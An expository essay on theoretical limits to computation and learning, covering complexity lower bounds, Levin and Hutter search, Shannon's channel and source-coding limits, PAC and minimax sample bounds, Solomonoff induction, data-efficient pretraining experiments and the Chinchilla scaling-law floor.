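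### Why strong lower bounds are rare

One fast method is enough to prove that a task can be done quickly, but proving that it can't requires ruling out every possible fast method, including those nobody has thought of. For most practical problems, the highest minimum anyone has proved is barely more than the time needed to read the input.

The most famous example is the question of whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes three results, from 1975, 1994 and 2008, that rule out whole families of techniques for proving that they differ.

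The 1994 result concerns most of the known ways to prove that a problem needs large circuits. If such a proof were strong enough to separate P from NP, it would also make it easy to break pseudorandom number generators, whose output is supposed to be practically indistinguishable from true randomness. The article also reports that in June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said anyone hoping to settle whether P equals NP should first try to show that satisfiability has no algorithm whose running time grows like n², and that they would fail at that too. Satisfiability is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

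The events of November 2026 may have changed this picture. After OpenAI's announcement, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. A day before the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n matrix by adding up a huge number of products. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the stronger result is Anthropic's, a proof that computing the permanent takes at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) additions and multiplications, where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

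The bound is much weaker at a fixed size. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it gives about three million operations for a matrix with 1,024 rows, when just reading the entries takes about a million. The best known method needs roughly 2^1024 operations, or about 10³⁰⁸. A theorem can therefore prove that a problem is hard and still leave the minimum number of operations at a practical size almost completely unknown.

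Long-standing methods can also turn out to be suboptimal. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, needs about n log n operations for a signal of n points, and for sixty years nobody improved on that rate of growth. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI now claims a method needing about n√(log n) operations and a proof that circuits of the same type can do no better. For a signal of a million points, the new method would use about 4.5 times fewer operations if the constant factors were equal, but they may well not be.

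### Functions without a best program

Two older results concern the idea of a fastest program. The first, which seems to allow endless improvement, is from Manuel Blum (1967). In *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions*, he proved that some functions have no fastest program, even approximately. For any chosen speedup, such as from 2^t steps to t, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that achieves at least this speedup on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on forever.

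The exception for finitely many inputs matters for a task of fixed size. Each new program may be slower than the last on short inputs, and the input length at which it becomes faster can keep growing. For any finite set of inputs, some program still has the lowest worst-case running time. Blum constructed his functions specially for the proof, and his theorem doesn't show that sorting or training a neural network behaves like them.

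The second result, from Leonid Levin (1973), is an automatic method for finding fast programs. It applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check. Levin's universal search runs every possible program in parallel and checks each one's output, giving a program half as much time for each extra bit of length. If some program of ℓ bits finds a solution in t steps, including the check, the search finds one in roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the input, so the search is within a constant factor of the fastest program. But for a program of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, that constant is about 10³⁰¹.

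In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Marcus Hutter (2002) reduced the factor to 5 by adding other terms to the running time. His program searches through mathematical proofs for methods that provably solve the problem within a proven time limit, while running the best method found so far. Its running time is at most five times the proven limit of any such method, plus the time spent evaluating time limits and searching for the proof. This extra time grows exponentially with the length of the method and of its proof. Hutter's result doesn't contradict Blum's, because the guarantee is relative only to programs that have suitable proofs.

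The fixed part of the computation in these searches becomes negligible for very long inputs, but it makes up nearly all of the total for a task of fixed size. Neither search determines how fast the best program is, so neither measures how much room for improvement is left. They do show that trying everything would, in principle, find a much better method if one exists, without any further insight. The computation this requires is the most extreme form of Weitzman's limit on processing ideas.

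### A field that reached its limit

Designers of error-correcting codes knew the limit from the start and eventually got very close to it. Noise on a radio link corrupts some of the bits, so a code adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct the errors. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, the transmission rate below which some code can make errors as rare as desired and above which none can. His proof used randomly chosen codes and gave no practical way of decoding them.

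Engineers measure a code's distance from Shannon's limit by the extra signal power it needs at a given data rate and error rate. The table shows approximate distances for codes that send one redundant bit per data bit and have error rates of about one bit in 100,000 or one in a million.

| Year | Code | Distance to the limit | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The Voyager probes' convolutional code | 4 dB | 150% |
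| 1993 | Turbo codes | 0.5 dB | 12% |
| 2001 | Low-density parity-check codes | 0.04 dB | 1% |

*Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2007) traces this history. Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima invented turbo codes, and the 2001 figure comes from Chung, Forney, Richardson and colleagues, who used blocks of ten million bits. Robert Gallager had invented low-density parity-check codes in the early 1960s, but decoding them was too demanding for the computers of the time, and most researchers forgot about them for three decades. A field can therefore stay far from its limit for a long time even after one of the ideas it needs has been published.

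No code can save more than that last 1% of power on the same channel at the same data rate. Engineers could still shorten the blocks and reduce the computation needed for decoding, because Shannon's limit covers neither. There is no comparable theorem for AI training. The entropy of text limits the loss a model can reach, but nobody has proved the minimum computation needed to reach a given loss.

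### How often algorithms improve

Codes and sorting might be unusual. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers a broader range, with algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It groups them into families by the problem they solve, 113 in all according to VentureBeat. The sorting family has 25 members, according to an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*. The analysis covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer.

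About half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved enough to transform how and where people could use them. For problems of moderate size, better algorithms brought at least as much improvement as better hardware in between 30% and 43% of families.

Many improvements to algorithms save more on larger problems because they slow the growth in the number of steps. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand, and about 50,000 when n is a million. Thompson told MIT News that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware for problems with billions or trillions of data points.

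An algorithm family can go without improvement because its first algorithm was nearly optimal, as with merge sort, or because nobody has found a better one, as happened for decades with the Fourier transform. The survey therefore doesn't show that half of all algorithms have reached their limits. It also provides little direct evidence about machine learning, where approximate answers are the norm.

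### Does complexity theory limit AI?

Some critics argue that complexity theory rules out very capable AI. Many problems in planning and design are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and the known exact methods for them take exponential time. If a method needs 2^n steps for n variables, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. On this view, greater intelligence would bring rapidly diminishing returns.

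Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, answers this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, first published in 2014. He accepts the theorems but denies that they imply weak AI. The theorems concern worst cases and exact solutions, while an AI system could settle for good approximations or replace a hard problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. They also ignore constant factors, which can make an enormous difference in practice. Humans face the same mathematical limits, and he sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. A small advantage in ability can also have large consequences, as when a slightly better competitor wins nearly every time.

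Chess illustrates his point. On boards of n × n squares, finding the best move provably takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet programs play far better than any human on the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

Finding approximate solutions or solving typical cases is not always easier than solving every case exactly. In *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results*, Johan Håstad (2001) studied logical formulas made of many conditions, each of which names three variables and fails for only one of their eight possible settings. Choosing true or false at random satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Håstad proved that, if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even for formulas whose conditions can all be satisfied at once. Modern cryptography relies on problems that seem to be hard for almost every randomly chosen key.

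This reply works for some abilities. If the usual conjectures are true, no AI system will read properly encrypted messages without the key. But the reply doesn't extend to writing, programming or scientific reasoning. People already do these things, so the cases that arise in practice can't all be intractable.

Exponential growth doesn't rule out large gains in efficiency either. The simplest way to find values that satisfy a formula of Håstad's type is to try all 2^n settings of its n variables. The best established methods need about 1.31^n steps, which is still exponential. With 100 variables, they reduce the number of steps by more than 18 orders of magnitude.

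## How few examples could a learner need?

A learner needs data as well as computation. A counting argument like the one for sorting gives a minimum amount of data, but this minimum depends heavily on what the learner already assumes.

### Counting bits

Suppose a learner has to pick the true rule from 2^k possible ones, and each observation has at most 2^h possible outcomes, so it carries at most h bits. Then n observations can distinguish at most 2^(nh) rules, so the learner needs at least k/h observations to guarantee that it picks the right one. In twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so twenty answers can single out one object from about a million. A learner that stops early can guess, but if all the rules are equally likely and its observations fall ten bits short of k, its chance of being right is at most 1 in 1,024.

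Most observations contain less useful information than they seem to. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely. The first toss carries one bit of surprise, but 0.97 bits would remain even if the learner knew the coin's bias. Only the other 0.03 bits are information about the bias, so identifying it with near certainty takes dozens of tosses. Similarly, a language model can learn only from the part of its loss above the irreducible loss.

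Adding up this excess over a whole training run gives a rough estimate of how much a model has learned. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the area under the loss curve above its final value. If the loss follows the usual scaling law and the model is very large, training on D tokens gives an area of

β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

where B and β are the constants in the law's data term. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. With B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the formula gives about 700 billion bits, or 88 gigabytes. That is only 0.05 bits per token.

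Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits. Acquiring 700 billion bits therefore takes at least 42 billion tokens, about 360 times fewer than Meta used. If a token could teach at most one bit, the minimum would be 700 billion tokens, about 21 times fewer than Meta used. These figures are rough, because the constants come from different models and different text. A larger uncertainty is that 700 billion bits is what a learner with today's starting assumptions acquires, and one with better assumptions would have less to acquire.

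### What learning theory proves

Real learners rarely need the exact rule. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which dates to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, a learner must, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. The number of examples this takes depends on how flexible the candidate rules are, as measured by their VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For yes-or-no rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, d is the number of features plus one.

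Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples in the worst case, provided that ε is at most 1/8 and the learner may fail no more than 1% of the time. The worst case hides the difficulty in rare inputs. Take d inputs that the candidates can label in every way, let one of them come up nearly always, and let the other d − 1 share a probability of 8ε. In n examples, the learner meets a rare input only about 8εn times. If that is less than half of d − 1, it never sees at least half of the rare inputs and can only guess their labels. Half of those guesses are wrong, so its error rate is at least 2ε on average. (Turning this average into a probability costs another factor of two.)

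With a million features and an allowed error of 1%, the bound is 3.1 million examples. If the learner knows that only ten features matter, but not which ten, d falls below 250 and the bound falls below 800 examples.

A similar result covers learners that estimate a number from noisy measurements. Suppose the number depends smoothly on p inputs, with its first s derivatives bounded. To reach a typical error of ε, the learner can divide the input space into cells of width ε^(1/s), small enough for a simple formula to fit within each. There are about ε^(−p/s) cells, and averaging away the noise takes about 1/ε² measurements per cell, so the learner needs about ε^−(2 + p/s) measurements in total, ignoring constant factors. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method has a better worst-case guarantee, so this is called the minimax rate.

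The number of measurements needed rises steeply with the dimension p, the number of inputs. Learning a function with two derivatives to within an error of 0.1 takes about 300 measurements for one input, 10 million for ten inputs, and 10⁵² for a hundred. Image classifiers have many thousands of inputs and learn well from about a million pictures, so the functions they learn must have much more structure than smoothness.

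David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem concerns learners with no useful assumptions. Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label, and all 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings are equally likely. After a learner has seen 1,000 labels, there are still 2²⁴ equally likely ways to label the remaining 24 inputs. Any prediction for an unseen input is wrong in half of them, so seeing 1,000 examples does not help the learner beat coin tossing, on average, on the rest.

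But treating all labellings as equally likely is itself a strange assumption, because almost none of them contains a pattern worth learning. Fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than the full list of labels.

What a learner assumes before it sees data is its prior, and all these minimums depend on it:

| Task | Examples with a weak prior | Examples with a better prior |
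|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rule on a million features, 1% error | At least 3.1 million | Only ten features matter: bound below 800 |
| Smooth function of ten inputs, error of 0.1 | About 10 million | Only one known input matters: about 300 |
| Labelling all of 1,024 inputs correctly | 1,024 | One of 1,024 known rules is true: at least 10 |

A learner that gives the true rule a prior probability of 2^−k must acquire k bits of information to identify it. Making that prior a thousand times larger reduces the requirement by about ten bits. A prior can come from the designer, from earlier training or, in a child learning to speak, from the genome. It can also be wrong, and a learner that assigns the true rule zero probability will never find it, however much data it sees.

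### Solomonoff's ideal learner

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. His learner considers all programs that generate data, including programs that use random numbers. Each starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The learner predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. As data arrive, the programs that predicted well gain weight.

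In 1978, Solomonoff published a bound on this learner's errors. Suppose the shortest program for the data source has K bits. The mixture gives that program weight 2^−K, so it assigns every sequence at least 2^−K times the probability that the program does. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total surprise exceeds the true program's by at most K bits, however long the sequence is. For a sequence of bits, the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most 0.35K on average.

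If the source's program is a million bits long, the learner's total excess loss is therefore at most a million bits, or 0.001 bits per token over a billion tokens. Ordinary training has no such limit under the Chinchilla fit. Its total excess over the irreducible loss grows like D^0.72, where D is the number of training tokens, and reaches about 2.5 trillion bits after 15 trillion tokens. No one knows how much better an ideal learner would do on human writing, because the shortest program for that writing would have to account for the writers and the world they describe.

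No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because that would require determining which programs ever produce the observed data. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether another will stop. A time limit makes the calculation possible, but there are still about 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ to try, the same factor that makes Levin's universal search hopeless in practice. The choice of programming language also matters, because translating from one to another adds a fixed number of bits to K, which is negligible in the long run but can be decisive when data are scarce.

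### When the data suffice but the computer does not

Encryption shows how much better an ideal learner can predict than a real one. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key, perhaps 256 bits, into a long stream of bits. The generator and its key make a short program, so Solomonoff's learner would have a total prediction loss of at most a few thousand bits and would soon predict the stream almost perfectly. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, nearly every bit of the stream remains unpredictable to any learner with limited computing time.

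Statisticians have found smaller gaps. Finzi and colleagues cite work by Berthet and Rigollet (2013) on detecting a pattern that involves only k of p measured variables. Roughly k log p samples contain enough information, but extracting it may mean trying every set of k variables. Under a common assumption about which problems are computationally hard, any fast method needs more data, on the order of k² samples.

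Limited memory can have the same effect, and this has been proved without relying on any unproven assumption. Suppose each example is a string of 1,000 random bits, labelled by whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. There are 2^1000 possible subsets and each label provides one bit of information, so a learner needs at least 1,000 examples. A learner that stores slightly more than 1,000 examples can nearly always find the subset by solving the resulting equations, which takes about a million bits of memory. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the string's length needs exponentially many examples.

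A real learner can thus often learn from fewer examples by using more computation or memory. The possible reductions in data and in computation can't simply be added together, because the method that needs the fewest examples may need too much computation or memory to run in practice.

### Gravity from a falling apple

The best-known claim that an intelligent enough learner would need hardly any data comes from a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to brighten and dim one night, transmitting a message that the best minds on Earth study bit by bit. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later discussion post, summarises the moral: Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, but still very inefficiently, and a huge team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies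 from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky goes further in the story's commentary, claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

A webcam frame with a million pixels contains 24 million bits before compression, while the equations of general relativity fit on a page, so counting bits does not refute Yudkowsky. But few of those bits concern gravity. Two frames give the apple's average speed, a third gives its acceleration, and only a fourth can test whether the acceleration is constant. A learner with one or two frames would have to rely on other clues, such as Yudkowsky's example of a blade of grass bending under its own weight.

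The claim about general relativity is weaker still. Near the Earth's surface, the theory's predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. A webcam resolves about one part in a thousand, so it wouldn't record the difference, and no amount of thought could recover it. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he claims only that the theory would be under consideration. But Solomonoff's learner gives every computable theory some weight before it sees any frames, so it needs no data to consider general relativity, only to find it more probable than the alternatives.

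Computation is also a limit, since trying every possible theory would take far too long. Scientists don't search blindly, and the people in the story already have mathematics and physics, which make some theories far more plausible than others. But then most of the narrowing comes from prior knowledge, which took their civilisation centuries of observation to acquire. The story makes it plausible that present learners extract only a small part of the information in their data, but it gives little reason to think that a learner with a practical amount of computation could extract nearly all of it.

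### Training with unlimited computation

Experiments can test how much less data a learner needs when computation is unlimited. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text. They expect data to limit developers too, because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training quadruples each year.

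The usual remedies are to repeat the data and to use larger models. Both eventually cause overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text and its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues reached a loss of 3.75 nats at best this way. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual value. When they tuned this and other settings for each model size, larger models always had lower loss, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 nats for an infinitely large model.

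Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points, improved on that. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 nats projected for a single model of infinite size, possibly because each model picks up a different subset of the useful patterns in the text. The projected loss for an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models was 3.17 nats.

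Kim and colleagues estimated how many tokens the usual approach would need to match these losses. Matching the projected loss of 3.17 would take 5.17 times as much data, but no one can train that ensemble. Matching the best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, would take 3.75 times as much.

They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for the three approaches had nearly the same exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and levelled off at nearly the same loss (1.89 to 1.96 nats). If these similarities are real, the saving is the same factor at every scale. However, each curve is fitted to four points, most of which are themselves extrapolations, and the training sets of leading models are about 10,000 times larger.

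Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest that reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speed contest, has since gone further with even less text. Entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, which made it ten times as data-efficient.

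Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the figure to 12.9 in June. They took their inspiration from Solomonoff's idea of averaging over many explanations of the same data. Their method has three parts:

1. During training, the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, repeatedly falls to a low value and jumps back up. Each low point yields a usable model, and each jump sends the search towards a different one.
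2. After a warm-up, each new model learns from the predictions of the one before it as well as from the text, so the later models improve on the earlier ones.
3. A small extra sample of about 132,000 tokens determines how much weight each model gets in the final average. Some models with poor individual scores get a large weight because they correct the others' mistakes.

The largest run produced 480 models from five starting points and reached a loss of 2.987 nats.

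| Result | Tokens available | Data-efficiency gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, best single model | 200 million | 2.09x | Trained |
| Kim and colleagues, ensemble of five | 200 million | 3.75x | Trained |
| Kim and colleagues, infinite ensemble | 200 million | 5.17x | Extrapolated |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 100 million | 10x | Trained |
| Mandal and colleagues, June 2026 | 100 million | 12.9x | Trained |

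The two sets of gains have different baselines. Kim and colleagues' baseline is a standard approach that they tuned for scarce data, including the number of passes over it. The Slowrun compares entries with a reference curve on which 100 million tokens give a loss of 4.73 nats. Mandal and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter model reached 3.80 after one ordinary pass over the same amount of text and 3.37 after four. Those losses already correspond to gains of about 2.3x and 4x on the reference curve. The new techniques and many further passes therefore account for roughly another factor of three.

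The method required an enormous amount of computation. The largest run went over its text 960 times, processing 96 billion tokens including repeats, to match a loss that the reference models reach with 1.29 billion. Using 480 models to predict each token also takes a lot of computation, although smaller ensembles of 16 or more did almost as well in the shorter, 256-pass run. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model with an eighth of the ensemble's parameters, which kept 83% of the improvement.

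The savings can be larger for a model that has already been trained. Kim and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving, but part of it comes from better settings. Smaller batches, meaning fewer examples per parameter adjustment, raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token run did not have that advantage.

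All these gains are about tenfold. The counting argument would allow a gain of between tenfold and a thousandfold for Llama 3's training set, even without a better prior. The experiments therefore do not suggest that learners have reached the information limit, but they do show that the resources needed rise quickly as learners approach it.

### Can computation make up for missing data?

Kim and colleagues also had a trained model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this synthetic text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was lower than the first model's and about equal to the 3.43 nats projected for a single model of infinite size. This is surprising because the synthetic text contained no information about the world beyond what was in the original tokens.

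Under the data processing inequality, a rule in information theory, nothing computed from a dataset alone can contain more information about the dataset's source than the dataset itself does. Finzi and colleagues accept the inequality but argue that it describes a learner with unlimited computation, which would already know everything that follows from its data. Working out some of those consequences in advance can help a real learner, because it doesn't already know them all.

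Epiplexity is a proposed measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing time can find in data. It is defined using the program that, among all those that run within a given time, minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the epiplexity. The expected number of bits is the time-bounded entropy, the information that looks random to this learner. A random string has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a simple repeating pattern has little of either.

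Measured this way, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator that turns k bits into n bits adds nearly n − k bits of time-bounded entropy. This information is useless for learning, but other simple computations can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested three cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change at each step according to a fixed rule. Language models were given the starting state of 64 cells and had to predict their state 48 steps later. They soon learned to predict perfectly under one rule and learned nothing under another. Under the third, they kept improving as they trained, because the rule produces moving patterns that a model can learn to recognise.

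The order of the data can also matter. In another experiment, some models trained on chess games that listed the final position before the moves, and others on games that listed the moves first. The models given the position first predicted their data less accurately, but they learned more structure, and after further training they were better at judging which side was ahead. Both groups did equally well on chess puzzles.

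These experiments used small models, and the theory behind them is incomplete. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exist if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, but their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, much slower than the growth they estimate for real text. They use neural networks for these estimates because nobody can search all programs. The simpler of their two methods typically gives values several times higher than the more rigorous one. High epiplexity also does not guarantee that the structure in the data will be useful for a particular task.

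Synthetic data cannot remove the need for observations about the world. If a telephone number is not in the data and cannot be inferred from them, no amount of computation will produce it. The formula that gave 700 billion bits for Llama 3 also estimates the most structure that today's type of model could extract from a fixed dataset with unlimited computation.

Chess is different because its rules determine which moves are best. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Tasks of this kind, including the search for formal proofs, require no outside examples, and only computation can be scarce.

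## How far can text and models be compressed?

No amount of computation can make text fully predictable, because text doesn't follow from fixed rules as chess games do. The unpredictable part sets a minimum loss. There is also a minimum size for a model that stores a given amount of information, because each parameter can hold only so much. Both limits come from the mathematics of compression.

### Prediction as compression

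Shannon's 1948 paper, which set the limit for noisy channels, also contains the source-coding theorem. Under this theorem, no lossless code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy of the source, but codes exist that come as close to it as desired.

Suppose a source sends A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each. A fixed-length code needs two bits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses one bit for A, two for B and three for C or D, which averages 1.75 bits. The receiver can tell where each codeword ends because none is the beginning of another. This requirement limits how short the codewords can be. If 0 means A, no other codeword may start with 0, so A takes up half of all possible bit strings. A codeword of ℓ bits takes up a share of 2^−ℓ, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. The average length is smallest when each letter's share equals its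 probability p, which gives it a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits. The average of these lengths is the entropy, here 1.75 bits.

A code designed for the wrong probabilities wastes bits. If the designer assumes all four letters are equally likely, the code uses two bits for each, 0.25 more than necessary on average. The waste is never negative, and it is zero only if the assumed probabilities are right. Likewise, a language model's loss is the entropy of the text plus the excess caused by errors in its predicted probabilities.

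Arithmetic coding turns any such model into a compressor:

1. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first token, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token.
2. It divides that part using the model's prediction for the second token, and so on. The final interval's width is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens.
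3. It writes down a binary fraction inside the final interval. This takes at most about two bits more than the model's total surprise.

To recover the text, the receiver runs the same model and repeats the divisions. A model with a loss of 1.94 nats per token, or 2.8 bits, compresses a million tokens to about 350 kilobytes. A better predictor gives a smaller file, and any compressor can also be interpreted as a predictor. But the receiver needs a copy of the model, which may be far larger than the file.

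### The Chinchilla floor

The best-known estimate of the entropy of a large text collection comes from DeepMind. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the scaling law

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

to their losses in nats. Their flagship model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters (N) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). For these values, the law gives

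1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94 nats.

About 0.25 nats are therefore avoidable, with a third of that due to the model's limited size and two thirds to its limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. Their best fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

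They traced the difference partly to rounding in the published exponents, which matters when D is in the trillions. With the unrounded constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.92 and the avoidable part is 0.23. The other cause was that the original fitting program stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all models instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

The two laws give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but imply very different prospects. The last two rows of the table compare the training computation with Chinchilla's, assuming the best split between parameters and data.

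| | 2022 constants | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Avoidable part | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Computation to reach 1.85 nats | 14 times | about 6,000 times |
| Computation to reach 1.75 nats | about 8,000 times | impossible |

Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, so two standard errors either side gives a range of 1.76 to 1.88. This range accounts only for scatter in the data and assumes the formula is right. The figure's colour scale stops at 2.00 nats, so both values of E are extrapolated below the plotted losses. A fit to another collection of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), implies an E of about 1.87, but different text has a different entropy, so this fit can't show which of the two values is right.

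Newer work gives reasons to distrust the formula far from the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports fitting it to small training runs and testing it on runs with up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival law that roughly halves the error within the range of one large set of experiments. For runs far outside that range, it was hardly better than Chinchilla's when both were fitted to the full set, but much better when they were fitted to another selection of runs. A law that is accurate within the data can still be wrong about the level at which loss stops falling.

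*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the practical advice from the Chinchilla experiments, to use about 20 tokens per parameter, holds despite the disputes over the constants. This doesn't help confirm E, because the best ratio depends on where the loss is lowest for a given budget, and adding a constant to every loss doesn't move the lowest point.

According to Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Shannon estimated in 1950 that written English has an entropy of about one bit per character. If a token averages four characters, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 0.7 bits per character, which is below Shannon's figure, and E is between 0.6 and 0.7. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it illustrates how a better predictor can lower an estimated floor.

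### What the floor leaves open

With current training methods, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 90 times as much computation under the 2022 constants and about 50 times as much under the re-estimate. But the source-coding theorem does not rule out a future method that halves it with no extra computation, or one that matches Chinchilla with a millionth of the computation.

Total loss becomes a poor measure of progress as it nears its floor, E. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that, with a large enough budget, E makes up nearly all of the loss, so every reasonable way of training looks equally good. A fall from 1.94 to 1.85 nats cuts total loss by less than 5%, but it cuts the avoidable part by more than a third under the 2022 constants.

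A large gain in ability can also produce only a small fall in loss, because loss is an average over all tokens and most of them are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a type of problem that a model can't solve, and a better model raises the probability of the right answers from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. An avoidable loss of 0.25 nats leaves room for 55 gains of that size. Avoidable loss also adds up over long passages. At 0.25 nats per token, a model typically gives a thousand-token passage a probability more than 10¹⁰⁰ times too small.

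How much a new method saves depends on which part of the law it changes. Halving B has the same effect as training the old method on 12 times as much text, regardless of how much text is used. Raising the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.30 is equivalent to using 4.4 times as much text at a billion tokens, 7.4 times at 1.4 trillion and about 12 times at a thousand trillion. A method that changes the exponent can therefore look unimpressive in small experiments but still easily beat other methods at full size.

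Such changes are hard to detect. Hoffmann's team estimated the data exponent at 0.28 and Besiroglu's team estimated it at 0.37, using largely the same experiments. That difference is more than four times the improvement in this example.

### How much a parameter can hold

A model's capacity is also limited. If a developer stores each parameter as an 8-bit number, N parameters have 2^(8N) possible settings, so the model can't hold more than eight bits per parameter, and measured capacities are lower than that.

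*Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes experiments with models trained on artificial collections of facts. Each fact consisted of a name, an attribute and a value, such as the USA, its capital and Washington D.C. Because the experimenters built the collections, they knew how much information each collection contained. The models stored about two bits of retrievable knowledge per parameter, even after the parameters were rounded to 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can hold at most eight bits of information, so at that precision better training could improve storage by a factor of four at most.

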